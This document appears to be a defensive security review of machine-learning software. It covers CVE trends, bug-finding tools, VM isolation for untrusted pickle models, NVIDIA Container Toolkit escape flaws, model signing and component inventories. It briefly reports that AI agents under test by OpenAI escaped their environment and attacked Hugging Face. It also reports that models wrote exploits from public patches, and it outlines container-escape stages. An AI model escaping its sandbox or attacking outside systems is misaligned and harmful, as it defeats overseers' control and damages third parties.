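Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained most from language models so far. The number of CVE records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Mozilla, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team also shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. This makes sense because owners know which behaviour is intended and can merge a repair without persuading anyone else.

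The figures are limited because an owner's record doesn't show how the owner found the flaw, and the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain. The three companies also have paid security teams, which many open-source projects lack.

Others argue that flaws are now found faster than maintainers can fix them. They cite the low share of bulk reports that maintainers fix and the accounts from OpenSSL, curl and Linux. The accounts are convincing about the workload in those projects, but none of the three is typical, since all are famous targets for people who hunt for flaws. The stable repair times at the Zero Day Initiative don't refute this argument, because they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed reports.

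Both positions can be right, since they mostly describe different organisations. A language model helps an owner with enough staff to check and merge fixes, but it can make things worse for a small project if strangers use it to report weaknesses without supplying fixes.

### Machine-learning libraries

It is hard to say which position fits machine-learning software. Lbath and colleagues don't give separate figures for it, so their review doesn't show how many of the 2,290 AI-credited records concern PyTorch or vLLM. The accounts from OpenSSL, curl and Linux don't measure the load on machine-learning maintainers.

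The best evidence on repairs comes from PyTorch. Yang and colleagues submitted patches for the 31 bugs they found with Phoenix, and the maintainers had merged 20, covering 65% of the bugs. Developers had fixed eight of the 42 bugs found by FlashFuzz and one of the 26 found by Centaur. This fits the view that maintainers need repairs more than reports. But the tools found different bugs, some of Phoenix's were probably easier to fix, and the papers may have allowed different amounts of time for repairs before counting them.

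InfraScope's results are less encouraging. Across the 20 projects and a further case study, Dong and colleagues found more than 20 new vulnerabilities. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVEs. Three of those four were in NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit for building models. Neither Phoenix's nor InfraScope's tests covered TensorFlow, vLLM, llama.cpp or Transformers, and neither team measured how much time maintainers spent on its reports.

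Agents may be especially useful for machine-learning software because the same mistakes recur across its projects. Among 232 published flaws with enough detail to compare, Dong and colleagues found nine cases of unsafe model loading in five projects. ShadowMQ also spread from project to project. An agent that started from Meta's flaw could have checked the other inference servers for it within days, but an attacker could have run the same search.

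Attackers can also use language models to develop exploits from published patches. Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits this way within hours, and GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each was released. Those tests involved browsers, but a patch to an operator kernel often adds a single check, which shows directly what was missing. Firefox normally updates itself within days, whereas the Keras downloads suggest that some users of machine-learning libraries stay on old versions for years.

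## How far can isolation and signing limit the damage?

Loading settings and scanners are meant to keep hostile code from running. Isolation limits what that code can reach if it runs anyway. Signing lets a user detect changes made to a model after its publisher signed it. Isolation and signing both help, but an isolated model can still give false answers, and a publisher can sign a malicious file.

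### Loading a model with nothing to steal

A program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. A container gives it a separate view of files and the network, but the program still shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system, so an attacker who takes over that system still has to break through the software that runs the VM.

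Suppose a developer at the leaf app's company wants to try a stranger's pickle model. A cautious procedure has five steps:

1. She downloads one fixed version of the model without loading it, and prepares a VM that already contains the framework.
2. She gives the VM a read-only copy of the model and no passwords or keys. On a rented cloud machine, she also blocks the internal address from which programs can request the machine's own credentials.
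3. She blocks all outgoing connections. Malicious code then can't send anything to its author or download a second program.
4. She loads the model under an account with few permissions and limits its memory and running time.
5. She copies out the results as plain text or numbers and deletes the VM.

If the pickle calls a function that starts the attacker's program, the program can reach very different things in the two places:

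| What the program tries to reach | On the developer's laptop | In the isolated VM |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, documents and shared folders | The model and a few test photographs |
| Passwords and keys | Cloud storage, the company's hub account, remote logins | None |
| Network | The internet and the company's internal servers | Nothing |
| A way to stay | A program that starts at every login | Nothing that outlasts the VM |
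| The model's answers | Can falsify them | Can falsify them |

The developer can also load the pickle in the VM, save the weights as safetensors and copy out the new file. Any malicious call then runs inside the VM, where it can do little harm. She must open the new file with a safetensors reader, though, because the malicious code could have written a pickle with a `.safetensors` name.

A model is harder to isolate when it is serving users than when someone is trying it out, because the server has to reply to users' requests. Malicious code in the leaf app's server could keep farmers' photographs and return them to an attacker who sends a picture with a certain mark. This exchange would look like an ordinary request and reply to a firewall. For this reason, PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* advises against giving sensitive data to an untrusted model even in a sandbox (an isolated environment).

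### GPUs, storage and fast links

Many ordinary programs need only a processor, some memory and a few files, so an operator can isolate them from everything else, but a large model needs more.

A machine-learning model usually needs a GPU, which a program controls through a highly privileged driver. A container doesn't have its own driver, so software outside the container has to connect it to the driver on the host, the machine that runs it. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, AI service providers tend to run different customers' models in containers that share a GPU. An operator can instead assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine (VM), but this costs more. Ten customers who each need a GPU for a tenth of the day could share one, but giving each of them a permanent VM would take ten GPUs. Some data-centre GPUs can be divided between VMs, which reduces the cost.

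Storage is hard to isolate because model files are so large. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it into a new VM at one gigabyte per second takes more than two minutes, so companies often keep one copy on storage that many machines share. Servers can use that storage read-only, but training machines have to save their weights somewhere. Malicious code on a training machine may be able to replace files that other machines will load.

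Machines that run one model together also exchange partial results constantly, and checking or encrypting each message takes time. vLLM's *Security* documentation page tells operators to put such machines on an isolated network, which keeps outsiders away but doesn't protect the machines from each other.

Even network isolation can fail because of a default in another library. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* describes a vLLM feature for moving caches between machines. Operators could give it a private network address, but the underlying PyTorch component listened on every network interface. The flaw affected only one way of moving caches, in vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4.

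### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to GPUs. It runs on the host while a container starts, and it handles the container's image (the package of files the container starts from), which a stranger may have made. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore let the stranger's code escape the container.

Wiz reported such a flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA fixed it on 26 September (CVE-2024-0132). NVIDIA's description, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), calls it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the same kind of mistake as in Diffusers. Wiz describes the attack in three stages:

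1. The attacker makes a malicious image and gets someone to run it. Some cloud services run any image a customer supplies.
2. The flaw gives the container read access to all the host's files.
3. Those files include sockets, through which programs send commands to the software that manages containers. Linux lets a program write to a socket even when the files around it are read-only, so the attacker can order that software to run commands with full control of the host.

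On a shared machine, the attacker could then reach other customers' data. Making the host's files read-only didn't help, because one of those files accepted commands.

NVIDIA published a second flaw of the same kind in February 2025 (CVE-2025-23359). According to its record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the fix changed how the toolkit handles certain GPU libraries inside an image. Some programs depended on the old behaviour, so NVIDIA added a setting that restores it but removes the protection. A team whose programs stop working after the update has a reason to turn that setting on, as with PyTorch's `weights_only`.

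The third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in hooks, small programs that the toolkit runs on the host during start-up. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the toolkit did not restrict environment variables before starting a hook. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and some tell it where to look for code. In its own record, which GCVE also reproduces, NVIDIA classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program may look for code in a place an attacker controls. NVIDIA gave it a CVSS score of 9.0, the same as the 2024 flaw.

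According to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*, NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8 and advised anyone who couldn't update to disable the hook. A safe configuration is hard to choose in advance. The first two flaws did not affect operators who used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a way of giving containers access to hardware, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 the third flaw affected only those who used it.

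NVIDIA's records include no reports of real attacks through any of the three flaws. Containers are still worth using despite these flaws, because malicious code that runs outside one can attack the host without having to escape first. But Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one stronger layer, such as a VM. Wiz sells security products, but three serious flaws in one component in under a year support its advice. PyTorch similarly warns users of TorchServe, an inference server, that loading an untrusted model archive in a container "does not guarantee isolation".

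Stronger environments can fail too. Lbath and colleagues note that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their environment through a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face and other targets. Operators also need a way to detect an escape. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that Hugging Face caught the intrusion by detecting unusual behaviour on its machines, not at the edge of its network.

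### Signing a model

A signature lets the user check that a model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has changed it since. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. The standard relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte gives a different hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a short configuration or 100 gigabytes of weights.

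Suppose a model consists of four files of weights, a configuration and a vocabulary. Signing and checking it works like this:

1. The publisher's program calculates a hash for each of the six files.
2. It writes the six names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the publisher has, and puts the manifest and signature in a separate file. The model files stay as they were.
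4. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the key belongs to the expected publisher.
5. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The user loads the model only if everything matches.

One signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't combine new weights with an old configuration, even if the publisher signed both versions. Covering the configuration matters because one of its text fields was enough to run code in Transformers. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, tells users to make sure, before checking the signature, that they have not added, removed or modified any files. An extra file like the `None.py` that got past Diffusers should therefore make verification fail.

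The check in step 4 is easy to get wrong, because an attacker can produce a valid signature by signing a malicious model with their own key. IBM's instructions therefore tell the user to check for a particular IBM email address. The instructions use Sigstore, a signing service that can remove the need for publishers to manage a long-term key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore issues a certificate linking a key to the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. A publisher that monitors the log can discover signatures made in its name without permission.

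A valid signature doesn't show that a model is harmless. If a publisher signs a pickle that deletes files, the signature will verify, and loading the pickle will still delete them. Signing also wouldn't have stopped the first malicious Ultralytics packages if the project's release job had signed whatever it built. A signature also stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the signed version, so an attacker can offer an old, vulnerable version with its genuine signature.

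A signature also can't reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed. Google (2025) recommends signing models during training and checking the signature before every use, whether a model is being uploaded to a hub, deployed by a company or used as the basis for another training run. Google says this assumes that nobody has compromised the training machines. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, so its signature can't reveal changes made after training but before signing.

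The user's program must also load the same bytes it checked. If it verifies a model on shared storage and reads the files again later, someone with write access can replace them in between. Copying the files to private storage before verifying them avoids this.

Besides NVIDIA and IBM, Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write it. These are announcements by publishers and hubs, but a signature protects only the users who check it. There seem to be no public figures on how many users verify a model before loading it.

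### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, usually with their versions. A build tool can produce one as it assembles the program. When a new CVE appears, the company searches its lists for the affected component to find the machines that need an update. Sigstore supports two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and can attach the lists to container images.

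In the GitHub post *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that an inventory for a model can also name its training datasets and the model it started from. The post distinguishes an inventory from a signature, which shows whether the files are intact, and from a provenance record, which describes how the model was built. A company could sign all three.

An inventory with enough detail would reveal the FFmpeg decoders inside OpenCV or a copy of LiteLLM inside a purchased AI platform, but not the code that SGLang's developers copied from vLLM.

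Lbath and colleagues found only recommendations to use inventories, and no measurements of their effect on security. The evidence is better for tools that use such information to propose updates automatically. In one study they cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and 3% of the updates broke the build. In another, most projects still kept outdated dependencies. Neither result is specific to machine learning, where one update can require a new GPU driver.

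### How strong is the evidence for general defences?

In their review, Lbath and colleagues grade one of 15 defences strong, six moderate and eight weak. A strong grade requires a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, with confirmation beyond a vendor's claim. A moderate grade means that someone other than a vendor measured some effect on real software. All other defences are graded weak, so a weak grade may mean only that nobody has measured the defence. The table shows seven of the 15.

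| Defence | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface (less code that an attacker can reach) | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of an operating system's core cut its attack surface by 50% to 85% |
| Compartmentalisation (dividing a program into isolated parts) | Moderate | After Chrome isolated websites from each other, reports of bugs that crossed between sites fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
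| Updating by default | Moderate | Silent updates reached half of vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates |
| Least privilege (only the permissions a program needs) | Weak | Practitioners' advice |
| Isolating systems that nobody can patch | Weak | Government advice |
| Intrusion detection with language models | Weak | Mostly a vendor's own results |

The low grade for least privilege applies to the VM example, since removing passwords and keys is a form of least privilege. Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, told Infosecurity Magazine that the defences that mattered were careful handling of credentials, control of outgoing connections and dividing up the network. Nobody has measured how much removing credentials helps, but code can't steal a key that isn't there. Lbath and colleagues also warn that none of their sources tested a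 defence against attackers who use language models.

Memory-safe languages have the best evidence behind them, but it comes from new code, and the frameworks already contain a huge amount of C++. Language models have translated C programs of only a few thousand lines at most to safe Rust. Developers write most GPU kernels in dialects of C++, and newer alternatives such as Triton still let the programmer calculate memory addresses. A full rewrite is therefore unlikely soon. File parsers and network code are better candidates for rewriting, because they handle untrusted bytes and usually need less speed than a matrix multiplication.

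Rewriting the libraries in a memory-safe language would also leave many flaws in place. In the count by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, memory-management and buffer flaws made up 47% of the total, but these include leaks and endless loops, which such a language doesn't rule out. The failures in pickle and Keras's safe mode occurred in Python, which is already memory-safe.

Reducing the attack surface works for existing C++ and GPU kernels. If the leaf model uses 40 of PyTorch's more than 1,600 kernels, the company could build a version without the rest, so that no request could reach a flaw in them. This doesn't protect against flaws in the remaining 40, and the company has to rebuild when the model changes. It also doesn't suit a service that runs whatever model a customer uploads. Turning off features that nobody uses, such as video input in vLLM, is simpler.

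Isolation works well for image and video decoders. The server can run a decoder in a separate process with no network access and take back only pixel values, so an attacker who exploited a memory error in FFmpeg would not immediately control the model server. Isolation is less effective for operator kernels, because a kernel needs access to the weights and the users' data, and a server often processes several users' requests together to save time. Isolating the whole server protects the rest of the company, but a kernel that reads past its buffer can still return one user's data to another. Preventing that requires a separate process and separate GPU memory for each user, which removes much of the saving from sharing a GPU.
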